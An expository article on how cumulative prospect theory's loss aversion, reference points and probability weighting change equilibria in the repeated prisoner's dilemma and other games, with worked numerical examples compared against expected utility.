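# Prospect theory and expected utility in repeated games: how framing and probability weighting change equilibrium outcomes

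## The two models of choice and the repeated game

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of each person's choice depends on what others choose. In a repeated game, the same people face the same situation again and again, as two shops on the same street do when they set their prices every week. Economists use repeated games to explain how people cooperate when they could gain by cheating one another. The standard results assume that each player maximises expected utility. The player multiplies what each possible outcome is worth to them by its probability, adds up the products for each option and picks the option with the highest total.

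Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, is a rival account of how people choose under risk. In their account, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and treat small probabilities as if they were larger. Kahneman and Tversky built the theory to describe single choices, such as whether to accept a bet. Whether the results about repeated games still hold when players choose this way is a further question, and answering it requires both models in exact form.

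### Expected utility and independence

A lottery, in the technical sense, is a list of outcomes and their probabilities. Under expected utility (EU) a person has a utility function u, which turns each outcome x into a number, and ranks lotteries by

U = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ).

The shape of u represents the person's attitude to risk. Someone with a straight-line u cares only about the average payoff, while someone whose u flattens as x rises prefers a sure $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. The formula uses the probabilities unweighted, so raising the chance of a prize from 10 to 11 percent adds as much expected utility as raising it from 99 to 100 percent.

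The formula rests on the independence axiom. As Phade and Anantharam (2020) state it in *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players*, if a person likes one lottery at least as much as another, that ranking holds after each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. The third lottery is common to both mixtures, so it gives no reason to switch.

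People do switch, though. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) tested the axiom on 156 money managers at a workshop, with payoffs that depended on how the Dow Jones index would change by the next day's close. The managers first chose between a sure $25,000 and a gamble that paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more than 35. Sixty-eight percent took the sure sum. The second problem was identical except that both options paid nothing if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell. Under independence, a change common to both options should not affect anyone's choice. Yet 77 percent now took the gamble on $75,000, and 53 percent switched from the sure sum to the gamble, a pair of choices that no utility function can produce. Ninety-eight Stanford students who bet on a football game,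 a tenth of them for real money, showed the same pattern at a slightly lower rate, 46 percent.

### Nash equilibrium and the indifference condition

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Some games have an equilibrium only in mixed strategies, where players choose their actions at random with fixed probabilities.

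A motorist can pay for parking, for a payoff of 1, or skip the fee, for a payoff of 3 if no warden comes and 0 if one does. The warden wants to patrol only if she is likely to skip. If she always paid, he would stay at home, and then she would do better to skip. If she always skipped, he would patrol, and then she would do better to pay. If the warden patrols with probability q, her expected payoff is 3(1 − q) from skipping and 1 from paying. She always chooses the option with the higher expected payoff, and is willing to mix only when the two are equal, at q = 2/3.

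The indifference condition requires that a player who mixes get the same expected utility from every action in the mixture. Oddly, this means the motorist's payoffs determine how often the warden patrols, and the warden's payoffs determine how often the motorist skips.

At q = 2/3 both of her actions have an expected utility of 1, and so does any random mixture of them, because the expected utility of a mixture is the average of the expected utilities of its parts. She therefore has no reason to depart from the one mixture that keeps the warden indifferent. This reasoning relies on betweenness, the property that a mixture of two lotteries is never better than both or worse than both. The preferences of players who weight probabilities as in prospect theory do not generally have this property.

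Phade and Anantharam (2017) report in *On the Geometry of Nash and Correlated Equilibria*, citing earlier work by Kerim Keskin, that equilibria in which no player randomizes are the same under the two models. A player who is sure what everyone else will do faces a sure payoff for each of her actions, and under either model she chooses the action with the largest payoff. The result covers games whose payoffs are certain once the actions are known, so it does not cover a repeated game that may stop at any moment.

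### The prisoner's dilemma, played once and played repeatedly

In the prisoner's dilemma each of two players either cooperates or defects. Let the payoffs be these, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting yields one unit more than cooperating whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 4 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. In a single play, the only Nash equilibrium is therefore mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although mutual cooperation would give each 4.

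Repetition changes the problem because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry explains, a player can use the current move to reward or punish the other player's earlier moves. The game played in each round is called the stage game. To compare streams of payoffs, theorists use a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. A payoff one round ahead counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, a payoff two rounds ahead counts δ² times as much, and so on. The discount factor can also be read as the continuation probability, the chance after each round that another follows. At δ = 0.75, the players can expect to play four rounds on average, and the chance that they reach the third is 0.75² = 0.5625, the same weight that discounting gives a payoff in that round.

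The uncertain end matters because players who both know which round is the last will defect in it. No later round remains for punishment. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning leads them to defect in every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give this as the classic case in which a long but finite game has far fewer equilibria than an infinite one.

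Experimenters almost always implement repetition with a random end. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, compared that method with three others that separate the discount factor from the expected number of rounds, including one in which payoffs first shrink at a known rate for four certain rounds. In theory, the same outcomes are possible under all four methods. In practice, the plain random end produced the most cooperation, and more subjects defected throughout when payoffs shrank. Probability weighting is another reason to distinguish the two readings of δ. People who weight probabilities can also weight the chance that the game will stop, but a payoff that shrinks at a known rate involves no probability.

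**The trigger strategy and its threshold.** The simplest way to sustain cooperation is the trigger strategy, which experimenters also call Grim: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. Suppose that the other player follows it. A player who always cooperates gets 4 in every round, a stream worth

4 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 4/(1 − δ).

A player who defects gets 5 once. After that the other defects for ever, the best reply is to defect as well, and every later round pays 1. That stream is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

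4/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 4 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ ≥ 1/4. For any prisoner's dilemma, the same steps give the threshold (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for defecting alone, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. Here the threshold is (5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = 0.25.

A player who defects gains 1 unit now and loses 3 units in each later round. At the threshold continuation probability of 0.25, the expected number of later rounds is one third, so the expected loss is 1 unit, which equals the gain. The calculation is the same in the tenth round as in the first, because the expected number of later rounds does not change. The threat of permanent defection is also credible, because once both players defect forever, neither can gain by returning to cooperation alone. The equilibrium is therefore subgame perfect, which means that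 the strategies remain an equilibrium after any history of play, including histories the players were trying to avoid. The calculation treats the payoffs as utilities, and a player whose utility is a curved function of money has a different threshold.

**The folk theorem.** Patient players can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. A payoff is individually rational for a player if it exceeds the lowest payoff the others can force on her, which is 1 in this game because she can always defect. Under the folk theorem, any combination of average payoffs that the game can generate and that is individually rational for everyone can arise in an equilibrium if the players are patient enough. Fudenberg and Maskin proved this for subgame-perfect equilibrium with discounting, for all two-player games and, under a condition on the range of feasible payoffs, for games with more players.

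The trigger threat can support some lopsided arrangements. Suppose one player always cooperates while the other defects in every second round. Their average payoffs are 2 and 4.5, both above 1, and with δ close enough to 1 neither can gain by breaking the pattern. In the prisoner's dilemma the harshest punishment is mutual defection, which is already an equilibrium of the stage game, so an older result by James Friedman is enough. It shows that players can sustain any outcome that is better for all of them than a stage-game equilibrium by threatening to revert to that equilibrium for good. In other games the proof needs more elaborate threats, because the players who carry out a punishment must have a reason to go through with it.

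Repeated-game theory allows so many equilibria that it predicts rather little. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called this multiplicity "an embarrassment of riches". To see how people play, they combined 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects from 15 experimental papers. By the seventh repeated game, 14 percent of subjects cooperated in the first round when δ was below the threshold, and 49 percent when it was above. The threshold evidently matters, but about half of the subjects defected even when cooperation was an equilibrium.

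One reason is that the threshold calculation is based on the assumption that the partner plays the trigger strategy, while a player who is unsure must also consider the 0 she will get if the partner defects at once. If she thinks the partner is equally likely to play the trigger strategy or to always defect, her condition for cooperating becomes 4 + δ ≥ 6 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.4. When this condition holds, economists call cooperation risk dominant. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that this stricter threshold separates high from low cooperation a little better (56 percent against 16 in the same round), though cooperation again varied widely on both sides of it. After a change of scale, the game with payoffs 5, 4, 1 and 0 matches one of the treatments in their data. At a continuation probability of 0.875, far above both thresholds, 86 percent of subjects cooperated.

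### Cumulative prospect theory

The 1992 version of prospect theory, cumulative prospect theory (CPT), divides a choice into two phases. In the framing phase, a person forms a mental picture of the options. This picture includes a reference point, the level against which she judges an outcome as a gain or a loss. In the valuation phase, the only one CPT describes with formulas, she assigns a value to each framed option and chooses the one with the highest value.

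The value function v does the work that u does under expected utility, except that it applies to gains and losses x from the reference point and not to final wealth. With the 1992 parameters it is

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain (x ≥ 0), and v(x) = −2.25·(−x)^0.88 for a loss (x < 0).

The exponent 0.88 expresses diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each additional dollar matters less the farther the outcome already is from the reference point. A gain of $200 is worth about 1.84 times as much as a gain of $100. This mild effect makes people more willing to gamble over losses, because the second $100 of a loss hurts less than the first. The factor 2.25 is the loss-aversion coefficient, lambda (λ), so a loss lowers value 2.25 times as much as an equal gain raises it.

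The weighting function w replaces probabilities. It has one form for gains and one for losses, which differ only in an exponent:

w⁺(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61) for gains,

and the same expression for w⁻(p) with 0.69 in place of 0.61. For a 5 percent chance of a gain, 0.05^0.61 is 0.161 and 0.95^0.61 is 0.969. Their sum, 1.130, raised to the power 1/0.61 gives 1.222, and 0.161 divided by 1.222 is 0.132. A 5 percent chance of a gain thus gets a weight of about 13 percent.

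All four parameters come from one experiment, in which Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford choose between lotteries and sure sums over three sessions. From these choices they worked out the sure sum that each student valued as much as each lottery, then fitted the formulas to each student separately and took the median parameters. The sample is too small to settle how large loss aversion is in general, but the data are informative about the shape of the weights. The table compares the weights from the formula with the median sure sums for a chance of winning or losing $100.

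| Probability | Weight if a gain | Median worth of this chance to win $100 | Weight if a loss | Median worth of this chance to lose $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 | $14 | 0.11 | −$8 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | $25 | 0.29 | −$23.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | $36 | 0.45 | −$42 |
| 0.75 | 0.57 | $52 | 0.63 | −$63 |
| 0.95 | 0.79 | $78 | 0.85 | −$84 |

A student who values a 5 percent chance of winning $100 at $14 is risk-seeking, since the chance is worth $5 on average. The same student is risk-averse when she values a 95 percent chance of winning $100 at only $78. The pattern reverses for losses. She is risk-averse when she would pay $8 to avoid a 5 percent chance of losing $100, and risk-seeking when she refuses a sure loss of $90 in place of a 95 percent chance of losing $100. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four attitudes. Between the extremes, the weights people give to probabilities change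 less than the probabilities themselves. As the probability of a gain rises from 0.25 to 0.75, its weight rises by only 0.28.

With the median parameters, the formula values a 5 percent chance of $100 at about $10, well below the $14 that the students gave it. Tversky and Kahneman describe their curve as a reasonable approximation for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and they warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. The odd valuations do not seem to come only from the students' flat $25 payment, which did not depend on their choices. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata in which students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session and still priced 5 percent chances at three times their expected value. Part of that excess may come from asking for selling prices,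 because people tend to ask more for a bet than they would accept in a direct choice.

In the 1979 version of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky applied the weighting function w to each outcome's probability separately, which can give a worse lottery a higher value. A 10 percent chance of $100 is better than a lottery with a 5 percent chance of $100 and another 5 percent chance of $99. But if each 5 percent chance gets its own weight of 0.132, the second lottery scores 15.1 and the first only 10.7, because the two 5 percent chances together get more weight than the single 10 percent chance. Kahneman and Tversky had to assume that people notice and discard the worse option in such cases before valuing the lotteries.

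The cumulative version removes the problem by weighting the probability of doing at least as well as an outcome, and then taking differences. For a gain,

decision weight = w⁺(chance of a result at least this good) − w⁺(chance of a strictly better result),

and for a loss,

decision weight = w⁻(chance of a result at least this bad) − w⁻(chance of a strictly worse result).

The value of the lottery is the sum of each v(x) times its decision weight. In the example, the $99 prize now gets a weight of w⁺(0.10) − w⁺(0.05) = 0.055, and the second lottery scores 10.69, just under the first, as it should. Phade and Anantharam state in their paper on the geometry of equilibria that moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one always raises a lottery's CPT value. Under this weighting, an outcome's weight also depends on its rank. The best gains and the worst losses get extra weight, and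 the outcomes in between get less.

### One lottery under both models

Consider a bet with a 5 percent chance of winning $100, a 45 percent chance of winning $10 and a 50 percent chance of losing $15. Under expected utility with a straight-line utility function it is worth

0.05 × 100 + 0.45 × 10 − 0.50 × 15 = 5 + 4.50 − 7.50 = $2,

and the person accepts it.

Under CPT, with the reference point at what the person now owns, we first sort the outcomes and weight them. The best gain, $100, gets a weight of w⁺(0.05) = 0.132. The chance of winning at least $10 is 0.50, so the $10 prize gets w⁺(0.50) − w⁺(0.05) = 0.421 − 0.132 = 0.289. The only loss gets w⁻(0.50) = 0.454. We then multiply each weight by the value of its outcome.

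| Outcome | Probability | Decision weight | Value v(x) | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +$100 | 0.05 | 0.132 | 57.5 | 7.6 |
| +$10 | 0.45 | 0.289 | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| −$15 | 0.50 | 0.454 | −24.4 | −11.1 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.875 | | −1.3 |

The total is negative, so the person refuses the bet, which is as bad to her as losing 54 cents for certain. The weights sum to less than 1, which is normal for a lottery with both gains and losses because CPT uses separate weighting functions for them.

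That 54 cents is the net result of two much larger, opposing effects. With the value function and the true probabilities, the bet would be as bad as a sure loss of about $3, because the $15 loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. With the decision weights and plain dollars in place of v, it would be worth more than $9, mostly because the weights inflate the chance of the $100 prize. If an experiment records only whether people take such a bet, we can therefore learn little from it about either effect on its own.

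The same bet can be described differently. The person receives $15 and can keep it or exchange it for a 5 percent chance of $115, a 45 percent chance of $25 and a 50 percent chance of nothing. If her reference point is her position before the gift, every outcome is a gain or zero. The exchange then has a CPT value of 0.132 × 65.1 + 0.289 × 17.0 = 13.5, while the sure $15 has a value of 10.8. She now gambles, although her possible gains and losses relative to keeping the $15 are the same as before.

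### Which part is framing and which is probability weighting

The reversal in the last example is a framing effect. Framing is any change of description, or any constant added to the payoffs, that moves the reference point but leaves the real choice the same. It acts through the value function, because the reference point determines which outcomes are losses, which count 2.25 times as much as equal gains, and where diminishing sensitivity starts. The other departure from expected utility is probability weighting, which replaces 5 percent with 13 percent and operates regardless of where the reference point is.

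Loss aversion departs from expected utility only when the reference point shifts with the description, with experience or with the play of the game, whereas probability weighting departs from it even when the reference point is fixed. Phade and Anantharam, in their paper on black-box strategies, point out that if w(p) = p, the CPT value of a lottery is its expected utility with v as the utility function. So a loss-averse person whose reference point never moves and who does not distort probabilities still obeys the independence axiom, and the indifference argument works for her as it did for the motorist.

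CPT also specifies the probability weights more fully than the reference point. The weights have a formula with estimated exponents, but the reference point has none. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that "no formal theory of framing is available", so anyone who applies CPT to a game has to supply the reference point from outside the theory.

Framing and probability weighting affect different parts of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Adding 10 to every payoff leaves the expected-utility threshold at (15 − 14)/(15 − 11) = 0.25, because the constant cancels. But for a player with a reference point of 10, the same addition turns a game in which every payoff is a loss into one with no losses. Probability weighting applies to a player's uncertainty about the other's next move and to the chance that the game continues.

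## Where the reference point comes from, and what moving it does to an equilibrium

Since a player with a fixed reference point and unweighted probabilities still obeys the independence axiom, the usual theorems about equilibrium apply to her. The argument has three premises:

1. She judges every payoff against one fixed number r, which does not depend on what anyone does in the game.
2. She does not weight probabilities, so w(p) = p.
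3. Her value function v rises with the payoff, so at any reference point she prefers more to less.

Because r is fixed, we can replace each payoff x in her matrix with v(x − r) before play starts. She does not weight probabilities, so she ranks her actions by the expected value of the new numbers, as an expected-utility player would. The new matrix is therefore an ordinary game, and Nash's theorem, that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize, applies to it. Because v keeps sure payoffs in the same order, her best replies to any definite action of the other player stay the same, so the pure equilibria (those in which nobody randomizes) are exactly those of the original game.

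Metzger and Rieger (2018), in *Non-cooperative games with prospect theory players and dominated strategies*, start from a game with money payoffs, apply the value function to the payoffs, and then weight the probabilities. Weighting the probabilities drops the second premise, and most of the problems this causes concern mixed strategies, which the next section covers.

The equivalence carries over to a repeated game if the player values each round's payoff separately and adds up the values. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 4, 1 and 0, mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single play at every reference point, and sufficiently patient players can still sustain cooperation when the game is repeated. The reference point does change how patient they must be, because the threshold depends on the size of the differences between payoffs as well as their order.

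Keskin's result that pure equilibria coincide under expected utility and CPT is stronger because it holds without the first two premises. *Equilibrium Notions for Agents with Cumulative Prospect Theory Preferences* (2016) allows players to weight probabilities. In Phade and Anantharam's account of his definitions, the reference point can also vary continuously with everyone's strategies. But a player who considers deviating keeps the reference point of the proposed equilibrium, so she compares sure payoffs against a single number, and the third premise is enough to give the result. Keskin also proved that every finite game has an equilibrium under his definition.

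### A shift of frame in a two-by-two game

Mixed equilibria do move with the reference point. Consider this game, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The row player wants Top-Left or Bottom-Right and the column player wants to avoid both, so there is no pure equilibrium. Each of the column player's actions gives him a payoff of either 0 or 1, so he is indifferent only when the row player chooses Top half the time, whatever his own value function and reference point.

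Let q be the probability that he plays Left. The row player is indifferent when

q·[v(4 − r) − v(−r)] = (1 − q)·[v(1 − r) − v(−r)].

The first bracket is the value to her of getting 4 instead of 0, and the second is the value of getting 1 instead of 0. If the first is k times the second, then q = 1/(1 + k). The table uses the 1992 value function and unweighted probabilities.

| Row player | Worth of 4 instead of 0 | Worth of 1 instead of 0 | Ratio k | Column player's probability of Left |
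|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral expected utility | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Reference point 0 | 3.39 | 1 | 3.39 | 0.23 |
| Reference point 1 | 4.88 | 2.25 | 2.17 | 0.32 |
| Reference point 4 | 7.62 | 1.70 | 4.47 | 0.18 |

With a reference point of 0, every payoff is a gain or zero, so only diminishing sensitivity has an effect. It shrinks the 4 relative to the 1, so Left must be slightly more likely to keep Top attractive. At a reference point of 1, getting 0 is a loss. Loss aversion more than doubles the value of the whole step from 0 to 1, but of only part of the step from 0 to 4. At a reference point of 4, every payoff except 4 is a loss. The step from 0 to 1 is now far from the reference point, where she is least sensitive, so Top becomes more attractive and q falls below 0.20.

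The row player still plays Top half the time in every case. Her frame changes only the column player's behavior, which in turn changes her earnings. Her average payoff is 0.5 + 1.5q, which is 0.80 when she is risk-neutral and about 0.84, 0.97 and 0.77 for the three reference points, respectively.

This assumes that the column player knows how she frames the game. Driesen, Perea and Peters (2010), in *On Loss Aversion in Bimatrix Games*, studied two-by-two games in which neither player is loss averse, but the column player believes that the row player is and adjusts his mix to make a loss-averse opponent indifferent. His mistake doesn't change his own average payoff, but it raises hers whenever her usual mix earns more against the column he now plays more often. In the game above, her even mix earns 2 against Left and 0.5 against Right, so she gains when he wrongly believes she is loss averse.

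### Candidates for the reference point

The traditional choice of reference point is the status quo, which is what the player owns before the game. If a payoff of 0 leaves her where she started, the row of the table with q = 0.23 applies. Driesen and colleagues object that this choice ignores what is specific to games. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman described a frame as a person's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies that belong to a choice. In a game, the contingencies are the other players' strategies, so a reference point set in advance leaves them out.

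Another possible reference point is the security level, the most that a player can guarantee herself. Mellers and Yin (2023) propose a similar idea for individual choice in *Reference Point Theory*, where people choosing between a gamble and a sure thing take the sure thing as their reference point. In our game the row player can guarantee only 0 if she must pick one action. If she may randomize, she can play Top one time in five and earn 0.8 on average whatever the column player does. With 0.8 as her reference point, q is 0.31.

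Schneider and Leland (2015), in *Reference dependence, cooperation, and coordination in games*, take the security level as the reference point and add a decision rule. Roughly, a player leaves the safe action if her gain when both players leave it exceeds her loss when only she does, provided the other player also gains when both leave. In the prisoner's dilemma the safe action is to defect. Under this rule she cooperates when the payoff for mutual defection is less than the average of the payoffs for mutual cooperation and for cooperating alone. They checked the rule against single-play experiments by Charles Holt and Monica Capra. When mutual defection paid 2 and that average was 1.5, 17 percent of players cooperated. When the average was 4, 58 percent did.

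These numbers fit the rule, but most explanations of cooperation, including altruism, also imply more cooperation when its payoff is higher. The reference point doesn't produce the cooperation either. A player who takes the other's choice as given defects at every reference point, as the equivalence argument requires. Schneider and Leland get cooperation because their player considers what happens if both players move together, which departs from best-reply reasoning.

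The other player's payoff can also serve as the reference point. Miettinen et al. (2019) point out that if people perceive being behind as a loss, the party that is behind in a dispute should escalate more when the outcome of escalating is riskier, the opposite of what risk aversion suggests. This candidate breaks the first premise more seriously than the others do, because the reference point now differs between cells of the matrix. If both players in our game judge their payoffs this way, q rises to 0.37 and the row player's probability of Top falls from 0.50 to 0.27. Pure equilibria can also change. Such a person prefers getting 2 when the other player also gets 2 to getting 3 when the other player gets 5, because the 3 feels like a loss of 2.

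The remaining candidate is what the player expects to get, and it has attracted the most theory. (In a repeated game the last payoff is a possibility too, and it moves as play goes on.)

### Reference points that the equilibrium determines

An expected payoff depends on the strategies, and the best strategies depend on the reference point, so the two have to be solved for together. Shalev (2000), in *Loss aversion equilibrium*, did this by dropping the fixed reference point and keeping unweighted probabilities. He uses a simplified value function:

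v(x; r) = x if x ≥ r, and x − λ(r − x) if x < r.

Here λ is only the extra weight on losses, so λ = 0 means no loss aversion and λ = 1.25 corresponds to Tversky and Kahneman's coefficient of 2.25. The model has no diminishing sensitivity around the reference point.

A reference point r is consistent with a lottery if the lottery, judged against r, is worth r. For an even chance of 0 or 21 with λ = 1, the condition is r = ½ × 21 + ½ × (0 − r), which gives r = 7. Each lottery has only one consistent reference point, because raising r can only lower the lottery's worth. In a loss-aversion equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply given her reference point, and her reference point equals what the equilibrium is worth to her. In our two-by-two game with λ = 1.25, the row player's equilibrium reference point is about 0.55, and the column player plays Left with probability 0.26.

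Shalev proved that an equilibrium of this kind exists for every finite game. Values change continuously with both strategies and reference points, so the fixed-point theorem behind Nash's result applies to both jointly. The working paper, *Loss Aversion Equilibrium* (1997), adds that a pure equilibrium of a game with no chance moves remains an equilibrium at every level of loss aversion.

New equilibria can also appear. In one of the working paper's examples, the row player has two actions that pay 1 or 0 depending on the column player's choice, and a third that always pays 0.4. An expected-utility player never plays the third action, because mixing the first two evenly earns 0.5 on average. A player with λ = 1 values an even chance of 1 or 0 at only 1/3, so she always takes the sure 0.4.

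Shalev distinguishes myopic from non-myopic equilibria. In a myopic equilibrium, the player fixes her reference point at the start and keeps it throughout, even when she considers a deviation. In a non-myopic equilibrium, she recalculates it each time she has to choose, and she judges each deviation against the reference point that would go with it. The two versions give the same equilibria if everyone moves once and simultaneously, but the equilibria can differ if the game unfolds over time, as a repeated game does.

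His example is a student with λ = 1 who can take a job at McDonald's, worth 8 for sure, or go to business school, where she has an even chance of failing and getting 0. If she graduates, she can take a Wall Street job worth 21 or try for a doctorate, which gives an even chance of 40 or 10. At the outset, school followed by the doctorate is worth 8⅓ to her and school followed by Wall Street is worth 7, so she plans on school and the doctorate. Once she graduates, 0 is no longer possible and her reference point rises. The doctorate is now worth 20 to her and Wall Street 21, so she would take the job. But if she expects to take the job, school is worth less to her at the outset than McDonald's, so she would not enroll. No plan is optimal at both decisions, so there is no non-myopic equilibrium. A myopic equilibrium exists, but in it she pursues the doctorate because her reference point still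 reflects the chance of failing, even though she has already graduated.

Driesen and colleagues call Shalev's myopic concept the fixed-point equilibrium. They object that different equilibria of the same game usually have different reference points, and that the reference point depends on the exact probabilities a player assigns to her opponent's actions. They propose two more cautious alternatives.

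In a maximin equilibrium, the reference point is the highest payoff a player can guarantee with a single action against the actions the opponent plays with positive probability. Because the exact probabilities do not matter, the reference point is more robust to small errors of belief. But it can jump when the opponent starts or stops using an action, and an equilibrium can fail to exist. In a three-by-three example with λ = 1, the row player has two risky actions that each pay 8 against one of the column player's first two columns and 1 against the other. A safe action pays 4 against both. Against the third column, all three pay 0 or less.

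If her reference point is 0, she mixes the risky actions, for an average payoff of 4.5, and the column player uses his first two columns. But against those columns she could guarantee 4, so her reference point should be 4. At 4, the payoff of 1 is a loss and counts as −2. The risky actions now average only 3, so she starts to use the safe one. The column player responds by sometimes using the third column, against which she can guarantee only 0. Her reference point should then be 0, and the cycle starts again. Driesen and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if either player has at most two actions.

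In a safety-level equilibrium, the player also takes her guaranteed payoff as the reference point, but she may randomize to secure it, and she considers all of the opponent's actions, even those he never uses in equilibrium. She calculates the guarantee after adjusting the payoffs for loss aversion. This reference point is unique, and an equilibrium always exists. All three concepts leave pure equilibria unchanged in two-by-two games.

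### Expectations about a whole lottery

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued that the reference point is the whole lottery a person expected, not a single number summarizing it. Someone who expected an even chance of 0 or 3 and receives 1 feels a gain compared with the 0 and a loss compared with the 3. Her total utility is the payoff plus these comparisons, each weighted by the probability she gave that outcome. The parameter η sets how much the comparisons count, and losses count λ times as much as gains.

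*Expectation-Based Loss Aversion and Strategic Interaction* (Dato, Grunewald and Müller, 2015) applies this idea to games. Besides changing the first premise, it makes a player's own mix part of what she expects. A mixture of two actions is therefore no longer worth the average of the two, and the usual argument for mixed equilibria fails even without probability weighting. Pure equilibria again stay the same in games without chance moves, because a player who expects a sure outcome and gets it feels no gain or loss.

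The effect on mixing depends on when players form their expectations. Dato and colleagues work through Chicken, in which two drivers head for a one-lane bridge. A driver who goes straight gets 3 if the other swerves and 0 if they crash. A driver who swerves gets 2 if the other also swerves and 1 if not. Under expected utility, each driver goes straight half the time in the mixed equilibrium.

Suppose the drivers have had time to think, so their expectations are in place when they act. A plan is then an equilibrium only if a driver who expects to follow it is willing to do so. With η = 1 and λ = 3, each driver goes straight about 40 percent of the time in the mixed equilibrium. If the other driver went straight half the time, both actions would average 1.5, but going straight would be riskier (0 or 3 against 1 or 2), so a loss-averse driver needs a better chance that the other will swerve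 before she will go straight. She also has only one mix she can consistently plan on. If she expects to swerve more often than that, she becomes attached to avoiding a crash and swerves for certain. If she expects to go straight more often, she becomes attached to winning and goes straight for certain. An expected-utility player who is indifferent would accept any mix.

Now suppose the decision comes suddenly, so that her expectations adjust to whatever she chooses. Mixing then only adds comparisons between outcomes, and because she is loss averse, each comparison lowers her utility on balance. She therefore never mixes two actions that lead to different lotteries, and Chicken keeps its two pure equilibria but loses the mixed one. If the other driver goes straight with a probability between 0.19 and 0.50, she swerves for certain, even though going straight has the higher average payoff.

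A game with no pure equilibrium may therefore have no equilibrium at all. The two-by-two game with the payoff of 4 is an example. The row player's two actions always give her different lotteries, so she picks one for certain. The column player then picks his best reply for certain, and she wants to switch. The journal version, *Expectation-based loss aversion and strategic interaction* (Dato, Grunewald and colleagues, 2017), confirms that an equilibrium may not exist when expectations adjust to the choice, and shows that one always exists when they do not.

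Dato and colleagues also describe a way to restore existence in the first case. They interpret a mixture as the shares of a large population that go straight and swerve, so no individual has to randomize. Chicken then has a third equilibrium, in which 19 percent of each population goes straight.

### Does a free reference point explain too much?

A theorist who can choose the reference point r after seeing the data can fit many outcomes. In the two-by-two game, varying r can produce any probability of Left between 0.18 and 0.32, whereas risk-neutral expected utility gives only 0.20. As long as r is one fixed number, no choice of r makes the probability 0.5, changes the row player's own mix, or changes a pure equilibrium in any game. If the reference point can differ from cell to cell or change with play, the theory can lose even these predictions, which makes the freedom to choose it a more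 serious objection.

One reply is that the equilibrium determines the reference point, as in the models of Shalev, of Driesen and colleagues, and of Kőszegi and Rabin. The economist then no longer chooses a number but still has to choose a rule, and the rules can give different results. In the same game with λ = 1.25, the probability of Left is 0.26 under both the fixed-point and safety-level concepts and 0.20 under the maximin concept. If expectations adjust to the choice, there is no equilibrium. An economist who picks among these rules after the fact still has much of the freedom that came with choosing the number.

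The better reply, in experiments at least, is to let the design set the reference point. An experimenter can pay the row player 1 before the game and subtract 1 from each of her payoffs, so that every outcome leaves her with the same total as before. Expected utility over final totals predicts that neither player's behavior will change. If the row player treats the first payment as hers, her reference point moves from 0 to 1. The column player, whose own payoffs have not changed, should then play Left 32 percent of the time instead of 23 percent, while her own probability stays at one half.

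The test is also demanding because the column player has to know about the row player's payment and guess how she feels about it. Shalev thought that a proper experiment would need a stage in which players learn how loss averse the others are. The experimenter cannot be sure that the row player adopts the frame, either. Metzger and Rieger cite evidence from Mei Wang and Paul Fischbeck that different people choose different frames for the same real decision. If only half of the row players treat the payment as theirs, the predicted change of nine percentage points will be smaller.

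## Probability weighting and mixed strategies

The motorist in the parking game was willing to mix because the expected utility of a mixture is the average of the expected utilities of its parts. That reasoning still holds with a fixed reference point but fails under probability weighting, as one person's choice with no opponent can show.

### Mixtures that are better or worse than both of their parts

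In an example from Phade and Anantharam, Alice has two actions. Action 1 wins $20,000 with probability 0.34, and action 2 wins $30,000 with probability 0.17. Her reference point is 0, her value function is x^0.8, and she weights probabilities with a formula by the economist Drazen Prelec,

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.6),

which has the same general shape as the 1992 one. Action 1 has a CPT value of 968.96 (a weight of 0.351 times a value of 2,759.5) and action 2 has a CPT value of 932.29, so she prefers action 1.

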